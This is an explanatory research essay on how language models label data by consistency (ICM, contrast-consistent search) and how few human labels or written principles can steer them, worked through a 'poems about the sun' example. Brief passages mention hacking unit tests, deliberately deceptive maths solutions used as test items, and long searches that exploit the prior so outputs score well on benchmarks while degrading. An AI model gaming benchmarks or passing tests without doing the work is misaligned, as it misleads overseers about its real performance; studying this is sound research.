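# Adding a few human labels or written principles to a language model's consistency-based self-labelling

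## How a language model labels data by consistency, and where human input can enter

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, or into a judge of other models' answers, developers usually train it further on examples that people have labelled, for instance by marking an answer as correct or choosing the better of two replies. Unsupervised elicitation means getting the model to apply a concept it already has, such as truth or helpfulness, without giving it labelled examples of that concept. One way to do this is to let the model label the data itself and keep the set of labels that are most consistent with one another. This works for some concepts, and where it fails, researchers have added a little human input in the form of a handful of labels, the name of a group, or a written list of principles. How much human input a concept needs depends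 on how the labelling works and how it can fail.

Human labels are expensive. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) cites nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference judgments behind Meta's Llama 2 chat models. A more serious problem is that people get hard tasks wrong. A model that learns from demonstrations copies the mistakes in them, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that training on human ratings can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. In one task from Wen and colleagues, five paid annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written and were right about 60% of the time. A model that learned from correct labels reached 80%, but the same model fell well short of that with the annotators'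 labels.

### The score

Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call their method internal coherence maximization (ICM). It starts from unlabelled items. A typical item consists of a question, a proposed answer and the words "I think this Claim is", after which the base model predicts either True or False. ICM looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels:

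P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items).

To compute one term, the program puts every labelled item except item i into the prompt, adds item i without its label, and reads off the probability that the base model gives to the label yᵢ. It does this for each item and sums the logarithms. A label that the model predicts with certainty adds zero to the sum, and a very unlikely one adds a large negative number. A hundred labels predicted at 0.9 each give a P(D) of about −10.5, while a hundred predicted at 0.5 each give −69.3. A high P(D) suggests that the labels follow one rule that the model can infer from any large part of them.

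I(D) counts contradictory pairs, using a logical rule that the researchers write for the task. For mathematics and factual questions, the rule is that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The penalty is light because the weight α usually starts at 50. I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so one contradiction lowers the score by 2 points, as much as a fall of 0.04 in P(D) would. Wen and colleagues found that a search using only the penalty left many contradictions, so they added a separate repair step.

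### The search

A dataset of 2,000 items with two possible labels each has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible label sets, which is too many to score. ICM therefore uses a form of simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. It does so less often as a number called the temperature falls during the search.

1. The program draws about eight items, labels them at random and repairs any contradictions among them. With no examples at all in the prompt, the model performs near chance. Random labels on the whole dataset put in so much noise that the search often never recovers from it.
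2. It draws an item, which may be new or may already have a label. New items that stand in a logical relation to a labelled one (another answer to the same question, say) get about a hundred times the usual chance of selection.
3. It gives the item whichever label the base model finds more probable in view of all the other labelled items.
4. It repairs contradictions. For a clashing pair, it tries every consistent combination of labels and keeps the one with the highest U(D).
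5. It compares the new score with the old. If the score has risen, the change stays. If it has fallen by some amount |Δ|, the change stays with probability exp(Δ/T), where the temperature T begins at 10 and declines with the number of steps n as 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), down to a floor of 0.01.

The order of the last two steps matters because a correct new label may conflict with several wrong ones already in the set. Since the repair comes before the comparison, the program can change those wrong labels before it decides whether to keep the new one.

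The acceptance rule gets stricter as the search goes on. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 based on the existing labels, and adding it doesn't change how predictable the others are. The new label adds log 0.9 to P(D), which lowers the score by about 5.3 when α is 50. The rule accepts such a label 59% of the time at the first step, but less than 2% of the time after a thousand steps. To be accepted, a late label therefore usually has to make the others easier to predict. When a search rejected too many labels, Wen and colleagues lowered α to 20 or 30.

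In a trial of 128 items, the program took between two and four steps per item, depending on the dataset. The resulting labels serve as examples in a prompt (few-shot prompting) or as training data, and on several standard benchmarks they worked about as well as correct labels. For texts too long to fit together in one prompt, a variant splits the data into parts, trains a copy of the model on all parts but one, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining part.

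The full search may be more complex than necessary. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested several simpler methods to find out which features of ICM account for its performance. One of them, bootstrapping, has the model label everything, puts those labels into the prompt, and repeats. Canavan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, report that bootstrapping produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. Predicting each label from the others may therefore be the most important part of ICM, and the weaknesses described below probably extend to the simpler methods.

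### Four claims about harmlessness

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with a dataset of four claims:

- Claim 1: lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Claim 2: honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Claim 3: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Claim 4: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small automatic checks on a program, and hacking them means passing them without doing the work. Claims 1 and 2 must get opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. Of the sixteen possible label sets, four meet both conditions. For comparison, the table adds a fifth, which labels every claim True. The paper singles out only the winning set, in the top row; the other entries follow from the definition of the score.

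| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Contradictory pairs | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0 | High: one rule covers both pairs, and it fits the usual meaning of "harmless" |
| True, False, True, False | 0 | Lower: one rule covers both pairs, but it reverses the meaning of the word |
| False, True, True, False | 0 | Low: honest conduct wins one pair and loses the other |
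| True, False, False, True | 0 | Low, for the same reason |
| True, True, True, True | 2 | Possibly high, through repetition alone |

Logic removes only the bottom row, and predictability removes the two mixed sets. The top two rows are equally orderly, so the choice between them depends only on what the base model has learned about the word "harmless", which a person supplied.

### Why a coherent label set can be the wrong one

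Mutual predictability on its own has a trivial solution. If every example in the prompt is labelled True, the model assigns True a probability near 1 for the next item, whatever that item is about. Each term of the sum then approaches zero, its maximum, so P(D) is nearly as high as it can be even though the labels carry no information.

Wen and colleagues removed the logical rule to see how often the labels would collapse into one value. On Alpaca, a set of paired assistant replies, they almost always did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they rarely did, and accuracy fell only moderately. The rule for TruthfulQA prevents the model from labelling every answer True but not from labelling every answer False, since it only forbids two True answers to the same question. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method succeeds because of predictability and that the logical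 rule mainly guards against the occasional collapse.

A label set that avoids collapse may still not express the concept the user had in mind. A dataset can usually be labelled in several consistent ways, and the score favours the one whose labels the base model best predicts from each other. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions: which sauce goes on a burger, and which goes with fries. Mayonnaise for both has probability 0.3. The other 0.7 is spread evenly over four combinations, in which the burger gets mustard or something else and the fries get ketchup or something else. Each answer of "mayonnaise" makes the other certain, so the mayonnaise pair reaches the maximum of zero on ICM's measure. With mustard and ketchup, each answer predicts the other with probability of only one half. The mayonnaise pair therefore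 scores higher, even though it would be wrong for seven people in ten if these probabilities described a population.

In the same example, a human label can rule out the wrong pattern without determining the right one. Once a particular person has said "ketchup" for the fries, the mayonnaise pair is ruled out, but mustard and "something else" remain equally likely for the burger.

More coherence does not always bring more accuracy, either. Qiu and colleagues ran a related procedure, which repeatedly resamples each answer in view of the others, on school mathematics problems with a small Llama model. In their best setting, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 36% over forty rounds, averaged over a hundred runs. The best round of each run averaged 46%, though picking the best round after the fact inflates that figure. In earlier trials, some runs had settled on narrow sets of answers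 that were coherent but poor, and the team had to draw half of the samples from the original prompt to keep the process stable.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older method introduced by Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applies the idea of consistency to a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text. CCS writes out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer Yes and once with No, and records the activations for both. It subtracts the average of the Yes versions from each Yes version, and does the same for the No versions, so that the bare word Yes or No no longer separates them. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, then gives the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the Yes and No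 versions are true. Training minimises a loss with two terms. The first, [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]², pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second, min(p⁺, p⁻)², keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. This loss does not determine which end of the scale means true. Burns and colleagues score both readings and report the better one, so their accuracy figures rely on one bit of information from the correct labels. They also describe a way that could, in principle, settle the direction without labels.

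### Salience, and three ways to miss the concept

CCS relies on the assumption that truth is what remains once the difference between Yes and No is removed. Laurito and colleagues, in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), object that the next most salient feature in the activations need not be the knowledge the user wants. Salience here means how readily a model uses a concept to explain a set of examples or a task description. Nobody can measure it directly. Canavan and colleagues infer it from the feature their methods ended up following, so saying that the more salient concept won summarizes the result but hardly explains it. The term is still useful because it distinguishes having a concept from using it. A search can miss its target in three situations, which call for different kinds of help.

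In the simplest case, the model has the concept, but nothing in the data or the prompt indicates that anyone wants it. Wen and colleagues built such a case from a private preference for poems that mention the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. Since the model can already recognise such poems, a small amount of information about the preference ought to be enough.

In other datasets, a second concept competes with the wanted one. Canavan and colleagues used political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and most of their methods sorted the statements by leaning even when prompted for correctness. Human input helps here only if it distinguishes the two concepts. For example, labelling a false left-wing statement does much more to exclude "left-wing" as the rule than labelling a true one, which does little.

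Labelling by consistency is hardest when the model has little information about the concept. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a model predict the majority opinions of different countries. They suspect that its training text was sparse or unrepresentative for some countries. For such a country, a search for coherence can still return a consistent set of opinions that people there may not hold. The theoretical guarantee from Qiu and colleagues also weakens as the base model's expectations move away from the process that produced the true labels. When the model lacks this information, human labels have to supply it, and there is no reason to expect a handful to be enough.

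All three situations show up as low accuracy. Burns and colleagues state that CCS presupposes that a small probe, given the correct labels, could reach high accuracy on the same activations. This provides a partial test. If a probe trained with labels succeeds where the unsupervised search fails, the information was there. The test becomes less informative as the number of labels grows, because enough labels can teach a concept that was absent. The number of labels needed is therefore evidence about which situation applies, and it also affects the cost of labelling.

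### Where an anchor can enter

An anchor is any human input that tells the search which concept its user wants. It can enter in four places.

The program can start from human labels instead of the eight random ones. These seed labels shape the early predictions, but ICM may draw the same items again and change their labels. Wen and colleagues tested how much the starting labels matter on TruthfulQA, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and correct, random or entirely wrong labels. Even the wrong labels caused only a moderate drop in performance, because the search corrected many of them. This correction helps when the model's predictions already tend to follow the wanted concept. If they tend to follow another concept, the same process could replace good seed labels with wrong ones.

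Fixed labels prevent this. Mahbub and colleagues first run ICM without human help, then look for the question whose label the other labels predict least well, get its true answer, and run the search again with that answer fixed. A fixed label stays in the prompt for every other item, so it can influence all of them. The coherence score fell after this step, which is expected because the best label set under a constraint cannot score higher than the best one without it. The drop therefore doesn't show that the human label did harm. However, if the human label is wrong, the search cannot correct it.

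Text in the prompt is the easiest anchor to supply, and some of it is always present. When Wen and colleagues label pairs of replies, each item contains the claim that one reply is "more helpful and harmless" than the other. The text can also be a persona, a short description of the group or person whose judgments the model is to predict, or a constitution, a written list of principles for judging answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Wen, Ankner and colleagues say that the algorithm gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves, so it still needs human input of this kind. In the longer paper they add that people must check whether the model reads a constitution as its writers meant it. Text names a concept but leaves the model to interpret it, so it helps little when the model doesn't know the concept well.

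Finally, where a method trains a probe or a network, human labels can enter as an extra term in the training loss. Canavan and colleagues train a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on a hard, unlabelled task and an ordinary supervised loss on an easy one, with statements about which of two numbers is larger. They hope that the unlabelled data will bring out concepts relevant to the hard task and that the easy labels will rule out concepts unrelated to truth. The extra term encourages the probe to match the human labels but, unlike fixing those labels, doesn't guarantee that it will. If the term's weight is small, the probe can fit the unlabelled data well and still get some of the human labels wrong.

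Qiu and colleagues analyse a combination of this sort mathematically. Given N human labels drawn at random, their rule picks the label set that maximises

(share of the N human labels it matches) − √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the label set under the base model, and δ is the chance that the accompanying guarantee fails. A set that the model finds coherent has a small L. The square root also limits how far accuracy on the whole dataset can fall below accuracy on the human labels, and it depends mostly on the ratio of L to N. A concept that takes twice as many bits to describe thus needs roughly twice as many labels for the same guarantee.

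That agrees with the account of salience above, but the guarantee covers the worst case, and its absolute numbers are of little use for planning. For a label set of 100 bits, keeping the gap under ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 10,300 human labels, more than there are items in any of the three benchmark training sets that Wen and colleagues labelled.

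## A private preference for poems about the sun, and how many labels would reveal it

One short sentence is enough to explain a preference for poems that mention the sun, yet ICM fails on it. This makes the preference a good case for asking how few labels a simple concept might need.

Wen and colleagues designed the task to be impossible without human help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's assistant models, wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers used prompts and a filter to ensure that only one poem in each pair mentioned the word "sun". The gold label, which counts as correct, always marked that poem as better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model did the labelling and was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

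Wen and colleagues write in their blog summary that if a user privately prefers poems about the sun, there is "no way for our algorithm to discover that preference". This is true by construction, because a user with the opposite preference would have given the program the same poems and instruction, and no method could have served both users. The failure therefore doesn't show how hard the preference would be to convey.

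A user could convey a private preference for poems about the sun by stating it in the prompt or by labelling a few pairs. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the poem experiment with either method. In the nearest test, Mahbub and colleagues named a group in the prompt and later held four human labels fixed. Their results transfer only partly, because a model has read a lot about well-known groups and nothing about this user, but the user's preference is also far simpler than the opinions of a nation.

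If the preference were stated, the model would only have to look for a word. A search for consistent labels might still help, because base models often respond poorly to a bare instruction. Wen and colleagues report that, with no examples in the prompt, Llama base models scored about 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on a set of mathematics problems. Labels matter most when people can't put their preference into words or don't realise they have one.

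### A rule and its mirror image

Even if the model noticed that the sun distinguishes the two poems in each pair, it would still have to choose between a rule that prefers the poem with the sun and one that prefers the poem without it. Reversing every label turns one rule into the other and leaves the labels equally consistent, so the model can predict the hundredth label as confidently from ninety-nine against the sun as from ninety-nine in favour of it. In the example of the four claims about harmlessness, the word "harmless" determined which way the labels should go. Here the word "better" would do so only if the model associated good poems with sunshine.

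CCS has the same gap, and when Wen and colleagues ran it for comparison, they reported the better of the two directions for each dataset.

The mirror image also affects how to read a chance-level result. A search that settled on "prefer poems without the sun" would almost never agree with the user, so its accuracy would be close to 0%. If half the runs found the sun rule and half found its mirror image, the average would be 50% even though every run had found the right feature. Anyone who repeats the experiment should therefore report each run separately. Accuracies near 0% and 100% would mean only the direction is missing, while 50% in every run would mean the labels have nothing to do with the sun.

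One or two labels can show whether the user prefers poems about the sun or poems without it. If the model applies the sun rule without error, a single correct label rules out the opposite rule. If it instead expects nine labels in ten to follow the user's rule, one label makes the sun rule nine times as probable as its opposite, and two make it 81 times as probable. It takes more evidence to get the model to use the sun as a criterion at all.

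### Why human seed labels may not survive

Human seed labels would give the search a better start, but ICM treats them like any other labels and may overwrite them.

When the clumsier poem in a pair mentions the sun, the user's choice goes against ordinary literary quality. Suppose the search has already labelled most other pairs by quality, so the model gives this contrary label a probability of 0.1. Reversing the label raises its term in the sum from log 0.1 to log 0.9, a gain of about 2.2. With the usual weight α of 50, the total score rises by about 110 if the other predictions stay the same. ICM accepts every change that raises the score, so it reverses the human label. The repair step can also reverse the label if a new item contradicts it and the model gives a higher probability to resolving the conflict that way.

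The same mechanism corrected many of the wrong starting labels on TruthfulQA, and it can't distinguish an unusual preference from a mistake.

Fixing the label prevents this, provided that the program skips the item both when it draws items to label and when it repairs inconsistencies. Any labelling by quality then incurs a penalty for contradicting the human label. Fixing "True" for the claim that poem A is better than poem B also forces "False" for the reversed claim, so one human judgment can settle two items.

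Seed labels could still be enough if they influence the search early. At the start, they are the only labels in the prompt. If the model infers the sun rule from them, it labels the next pairs by that rule, and those labels make the seeds easier to predict. Once most labels follow the sun rule, overwriting the seeds would not make the labels more consistent.

Qiu and colleagues saw a minority pattern take over in a related search. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve questions about science and four about emotional troubles, then resampled the answers over 2,048 rounds, generating each answer with the others in view. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, which hardly changed, and by the end the model was explaining photosynthesis in the language of spiritual consolation. Qiu and colleagues call this set-up lightly cherry-picked, and two other set-ups gave less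 consistent results. The experiment also used an assistant model and no human labels, so it shows only that a quarter of the items can sometimes shift the style of the rest.

### Four labels as evidence

We can roughly estimate how many labels the model would need to infer the sun rule by treating it as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with some odds between two explanations and updates them with each label. The probabilities in this calculation and the next are assumed for illustration. No experiment has measured them, and both calculations hold them constant.

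Suppose the model initially assigns the rule "prefer the better-written poem" a thousand times the probability of the rule "prefer the poem with the sun". Then a human label favours a poem with the sun over a better-written one without it. Allowing for some labelling mistakes, the sun rule predicts this label with probability 0.9 and the quality rule with probability 0.1. The label therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the sun rule by nine.

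Three contrary labels multiply the odds by 9³ = 729, which isn't quite enough to overcome the starting odds of a thousand to one against the sun rule. Four multiply them by 9⁴ = 6,561, which puts the sun rule ahead by about 6.6 to 1, a probability of 87%. A fifth label raises that to 98%. The number of labels needed depends only weakly on the starting odds. Even at a million to one against, seven contrary labels would put the sun rule ahead.

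A label that favours the sun poem doesn't count if that poem is also the better one, because both rules predict that label. If subject and quality are unrelated, the sun poem is the better one in about half of all pairs, so a user who labels randomly chosen pairs would need about eight labels to get four that favour the worse poem. A user who deliberately chooses pairs in which the sun poem is worse could get them with four labels.

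This calculation covers only two rules, but a real model could use many more. The poems about the sun may also be more cheerful, or more often about nature. "Prefer the cheerful poem" would then fit most of the same labels and score well on this dataset, but fail on a gloomy poem about a desert sun. To rule it out, the user has to label pairs in which the more cheerful poem is not the one about the sun.

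### Why ICM may need more than four

ICM compares two rules by adding up how well the model predicts every label in the pool, both the human labels and the many that the program supplied. This changes how many human labels it would take to reveal the preference.

Consider a pool of 100 pairs in which a few contrary labels are fixed. One candidate follows quality everywhere else. Suppose that the model then predicts each ordinary label at 0.9 and each fixed contrary label at 0.1. The other candidate follows the sun rule everywhere, and the model predicts all 100 labels at 0.8, slightly less well because the rule is less familiar. With natural logarithms, the sun labelling has a mutual predictability of

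100 × log 0.8 = −22.3.

With five contrary labels, the quality labelling reaches

95 × log 0.9 + 5 × log 0.1 = −21.5,

which is still the higher score, so five labels are too few. With six, it falls to −23.7 and the sun labelling wins. For a pool of 1,000 pairs, the same probabilities give a threshold of 54 contrary labels.

The threshold grows because the sun rule is slightly worse at predicting every pair. Giving a label probability 0.8 instead of 0.9 lowers its log score by log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.118, per pair. A contrary label lowers the quality labelling's log score by log 9, or about 2.2, but only once. The contrary labels therefore have to make up about 5.4% of the pool, however large it is. Over 100 pairs, the sun rule's losses add up to odds of about 130,000 to 1 against it. Each contrary label shifts the odds by a factor of nine, so five can't overcome this and six can. Over 1,000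 pairs, the odds have more than fifty digits. Each additional unlabelled pair works like more evidence for quality, although it reveals nothing new about the user.

The result depends heavily on how well the model can apply the unfamiliar rule, as the table below shows. There, the quality rule stays at 0.9 for ordinary labels and 0.1 for contrary ones.

| Probability the sun rule gives each label | Contrary labels needed for 100 pairs | Contrary labels needed for 1,000 pairs |
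|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12 | 115 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 54 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row the two rules predict equally well, and a single contrary label breaks the tie. The model could well apply the sun rule more reliably than its idea of quality, since spotting a word is easier than judging a poem. The sun labelling would then score higher even without human labels, and the method could have failed on the poems because its search didn't find that labelling. At each step the program proposes the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given the current labels. Once most of those labels follow quality, the program has little chance of moving to the sun rule one pair at a time, because its first changes to contrary pairs would look like mistakes.

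Wen and colleagues could test this by comparing the score of the gold labels with the score of the labels that ICM found. If the gold labels score higher, a few good seed labels might be enough. If they score lower, the search will probably change the seeds, and the user needs to fix enough labels to change which labelling scores highest.

The timing of the labels matters for the same reason. If the user puts four contrary labels in the prompt at the start, with no others, they have to outweigh only the low probability that the model initially gives to a preference for the sun. If the user adds them after the program has labelled 1,000 pairs by quality, they have to outweigh those labels too. Starting with a small pool may therefore help. For 20 pairs, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a threshold of two contrary labels, and the finished labels could then serve as examples for the remaining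 pairs. This procedure is also untested on the poems.

The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that the probabilities stay constant. A real model would give the quality rule less weight as contrary labels accumulated in its prompt, which would lower the threshold. But it might also treat those labels as a few exceptions and keep predicting the other pairs by quality.

### Coherence as a penalty on label sets

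Qiu and colleagues give a more general account of how human labels and consistency work together. They treat the problem as semi-supervised learning, in which a learner has a few labelled items and many unlabelled ones. Matching the human labels is not enough, because with four labels for 100 pairs, 2⁹⁶ label sets match all four, and most of them are nonsense on the other 96 pairs. The learner also needs a regularizer, a penalty that makes it prefer some label sets to others before it has seen any evidence.

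Their penalty is based on a quantity they call coherence. The model predicts the labels in order, each from the labels before it, and coherence is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities it gives them. In ICM's sum, the model predicts each label from all the others, including later ones. If the model's predictions obey the chain rule of probability, the coherence of a label set is the logarithm of its joint probability, and the negative of that is the number of bits needed to describe the set. Models that learn from examples in a prompt obey the chain rule only approximately, because the order of the examples can affect the predictions, and Qiu and colleagues have no general bound on the error.

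The two sums treat an improbable rule differently. Suppose the sun rule and the quality rule both predict labels at 0.9, but the model starts at a thousand to one against the sun rule. In ICM's sum, these starting odds have no effect, because the model predicts each label after seeing 99 others that already reveal the rule. In the coherence sum, the model gives the first few sun labels a low probability, which lowers the sun labelling's score by about ten bits in total. The sun rule then needs four labels that contradict the quality rule to overtake it, as in the Bayesian calculation, however many pairs there are. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two sums nearly agree once additional labels hardly change the predictions, which leaves the early labels as the main source of disagreement.

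Qiu and colleagues' objective scores a label set by the share of the N human labels it matches, minus a square-root penalty that grows with L, the number of bits in the label set. The penalty shrinks as N grows, so a user who supplies more labels can justify a label set that is less natural to the model.

A user can also add human labels without a separate term for agreement, by putting them into the model's prompt or training data and then searching for the most coherent labels for everything else. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under the chain rule, the coherence of the human labels plus the coherence of the remaining labels equals the coherence of the whole set. The human labels are fixed, so maximising the coherence of the rest also maximises the total. The identity doesn't cover seed labels, because the search may overwrite them and so they don't constrain the final set.

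### What the guarantee asks for

A rule with prior odds of a thousand to one against it takes about ten bits to single out. If δ, the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, is 0.05, the penalty formula requires about 1,290 human labels to bring the penalty for this rule down to 0.1, compared with roughly 10,300 for a 100-bit rule. With only four labels, the penalty for the ten-bit rule is 1.79. Accuracy always lies between 0 and 1, so a penalty that large makes the guarantee uninformative.

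The Bayesian calculation gave a figure of four labels for what looks like the same concept, but it solved an easier problem, which was to find the more probable of two known rules. The guarantee has to hold for every possible label set at once, including sets that match the human labels by luck, with no assumption about which set is true. It also covers human labels drawn at random, so the number it requires doesn't fall when a user picks the most revealing pairs.

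Much of the difference comes from allowing for label sets that disagree with some of the human labels. Suppose the human labels contain no errors and the learner discards every set that disagrees with even one of them. A set that is wrong on at least a tenth of the pairs then passes N random checks with probability at most 0.9ᴺ. At the same 5% risk and for 90% accuracy, a standard argument in learning theory gives about 95 labels for the ten-bit concept and about 690 for the 100-bit one. These are still worst-case figures, but they are less than a tenth of the earlier ones, for the same concepts and model.

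In other respects, 1,290 is too low. A penalty of 0.1 limits the gap for a given label set, but Qiu and colleagues' result counts the penalty twice to guarantee that the set chosen by the objective is 90% accurate. This raises the requirement to about 5,150 labels. The figure of ten bits also assumes that the model applies the sun rule perfectly once it has identified it. If the model gives each label a probability of only 0.9, every pair adds 0.15 bits. The sun labelling of 1,000 pairs then takes about 162 bits, and the formula requires roughly 16,500 human labels, many times the number of pairs.

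The number of labels needed in practice depends on how informative they are and how quickly the model learns the rule, neither of which appears in the formula.

### Which model, and how many unlabelled items

Qiu and colleagues' main theoretical result, Theorem 5.5, concerns the choice of the model that measures coherence, which they call the prior because it supplies the search's starting expectations. According to the theorem, the guaranteed accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generated the true labels. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best available prior for general knowledge because it has learned from the largest sample. But the true labels for the poems come from one person's taste, which a general model has never seen, so a model trained on that person's earlier choices could be a much better prior.

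The theorem holds only when the risk δ is so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the number of bits in a typical label set. For a ten-bit set, δ must be far below one in a thousand, and for a 100-bit set it must be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The usual 5% corresponds to 4.3 bits, so the theorem doesn't apply to the label counts above, which come from the more basic guarantee. The printed bound also adds an entropy term that the preceding line of the proof subtracts, which makes the bound look stronger than the proof allows. The term doesn't depend on the prior, so it doesn't affect which prior is best.

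Qiu and colleagues caution that maximising a lower bound on accuracy doesn't make a method the most accurate in practice, and that a method that is best in the worst case can do worse than others on typical problems. They haven't compared coherence with other regularizers, but they compared three kinds of prior by using the base, chat and reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models to score answers from eight other systems. They then checked whether the systems with more coherent answers also had higher ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots. The trend with model size was most favourable for the base models and least favourable for the chat models. This fits the theorem, but eight systems are a small sample, and users' votes measure popularity at least as much as truth.

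People who use these methods often maximise coherence alone, with no term for agreement with human labels. In Conjecture 5.9, Qiu and colleagues propose that this amounts to maximising the full objective if the model has already learned from the labelled items and the number of unlabelled items roughly equals the effective number of labelled items of the same kind. Their argument relies on two approximations that they don't prove: that the total training loss is roughly linear in accuracy times the number of samples, and that per-question averages stabilise as the number of questions grows. They use the conjecture only for intuition and practical guidance.

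For questions of fact, the model's training text works like an enormous stock of labels, so a pool of a few thousand questions is no problem. For the sun preference, the only relevant labels are the ones the user provides. Under the guidance, eight labels would be enough for a pool of perhaps a few dozen pairs at most, while the benchmark training sets of Wen and colleagues contain more than 2,000 items each. In the calculation with ICM's sum, the required number of labels also rises in proportion to the pool, although the threshold of 5.4% is more lenient.

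### When the theory predicts failure

Qiu and colleagues expect too large a pool to be one cause of failure. If the unlabelled items all come from a narrow area that the labelled data barely cover, the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large. The poems are an extreme case because the data contain no information about the user's taste.

They also expect trouble when the wanted labels are less coherent than an average label set drawn from the model. The theorem then guarantees nothing, and the search may end in a set that is coherent but false. However, the search can still fail when the wanted labels are more coherent than average. In the example with 100 pairs, suppose both rules predict labels at 0.9 and the sun rule starts at a thousand to one against. A label set drawn at random from the model takes about 47 bits to describe and the sun labelling about 25, so the sun labelling passes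 the test easily. But the quality labelling takes only 15 bits, so an unaided search for the most coherent set would choose it instead.

A third kind of failure occurs when the prior differs slightly from what people want. Qiu and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy only modestly, but they warn that a long search can exploit the difference and lose other qualities entirely. After many rounds of resampling, some of their models' answers read unnaturally but still score well on automatic benchmarks.

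The experiments supporting the theory mostly concern questions on which the model already has relevant knowledge, and none tests a preference that only the user knows. In one experiment, a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters judged GPT-5's solutions to difficult mathematics problems, some honest and some deliberately deceptive. It gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one separately, but the honest ones scored higher when it measured how much related solutions supported one another. On school mathematics, resampling for coherence raised a small Llama model's accuracy on 200 held-out questions from roughly 30% to 40%.

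To limit these failures, Qiu and colleagues suggest stopping the search early, using fewer unlabelled items, or letting the search accept less coherent labels more often. The right setting depends on whether the results are getting better or worse, and only the user can judge that for a private preference. Labelling ten randomly chosen pairs would give the user a basic check. Random labels would agree with the user on nine or more pairs only about 1% of the time, and labels that are 90% accurate would do so about 74% of the time. These ten labels have to stay out of the search, so the check could take more human effort than the four labels that might have revealed the preference.

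## Concepts that needed no human labels, from truth to everyday morality

Unlike a user's private preference for poems about the sun, the concepts of truth, arithmetic and helpfulness appear throughout a language model's training text. For these concepts, Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on its own labels does about as well as one trained on correct labels. Later researchers found that much simpler methods come close to this result, and that one of the benchmarks contained more human information than it seemed to.

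### Truth, mathematics and helpfulness

Wen and colleagues ran ICM on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, on Alpaca's paired replies and on GSM8K, where the model judges language models' solutions to school mathematics problems. ICM labelled 2,560 training items each for TruthfulQA and GSM8K and 2,048 for Alpaca. They then fine-tuned the base model (trained it further) on these labels and measured its accuracy on separate test items. They used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and one with 70 billion for the other two.

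For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on gold labels, or on human annotators' labels for Alpaca. They also tried labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant model, taking the majority of ten answers for each item.

| Benchmark | ICM labels | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one annotator per pair) | 65.2% |

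The Alpaca result is the only one in which ICM beat human labels, and the comparison put the human labels at a disadvantage. One person labelled each training pair, whereas the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. One person's choice reflects some individual taste and carelessness, which a vote partly averages out. ICM's lead of 2.5 percentage points is about 23 of the 933 test pairs, and it doesn't show that ICM would beat training labels from four people.

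Wen and colleagues also checked whether the models just tolerate bad labels. They randomly flipped some labels in a correct set until it was exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as examples in prompts. ICM's labels worked substantially better. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task, so even the mistakes follow a pattern the model can use.

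Model size also matters. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than gold labels with the 8-billion-parameter model but matched them with the larger one, so a smaller model may need some human labels for a concept that a larger model can learn without them.

### Starting from correct, random or wrong labels

On TruthfulQA, where the smaller Llama model already favoured the right concept, starting from a few correct human labels gave about the same average accuracy as starting from random labels. The correct labels did make accuracy vary slightly less between runs.

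Entirely wrong starting labels did only moderate harm, even though they consistently call false answers True. This is presumably because the model already strongly predicts which claims people call true. Starting labels add little when a concept is this salient.

### How much simpler methods achieve

Shrivastava and colleagues measured each of their simpler methods by the share of a gap that it closes:

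(accuracy of the method − accuracy without examples or training) / (accuracy with gold labels − accuracy without examples or training).

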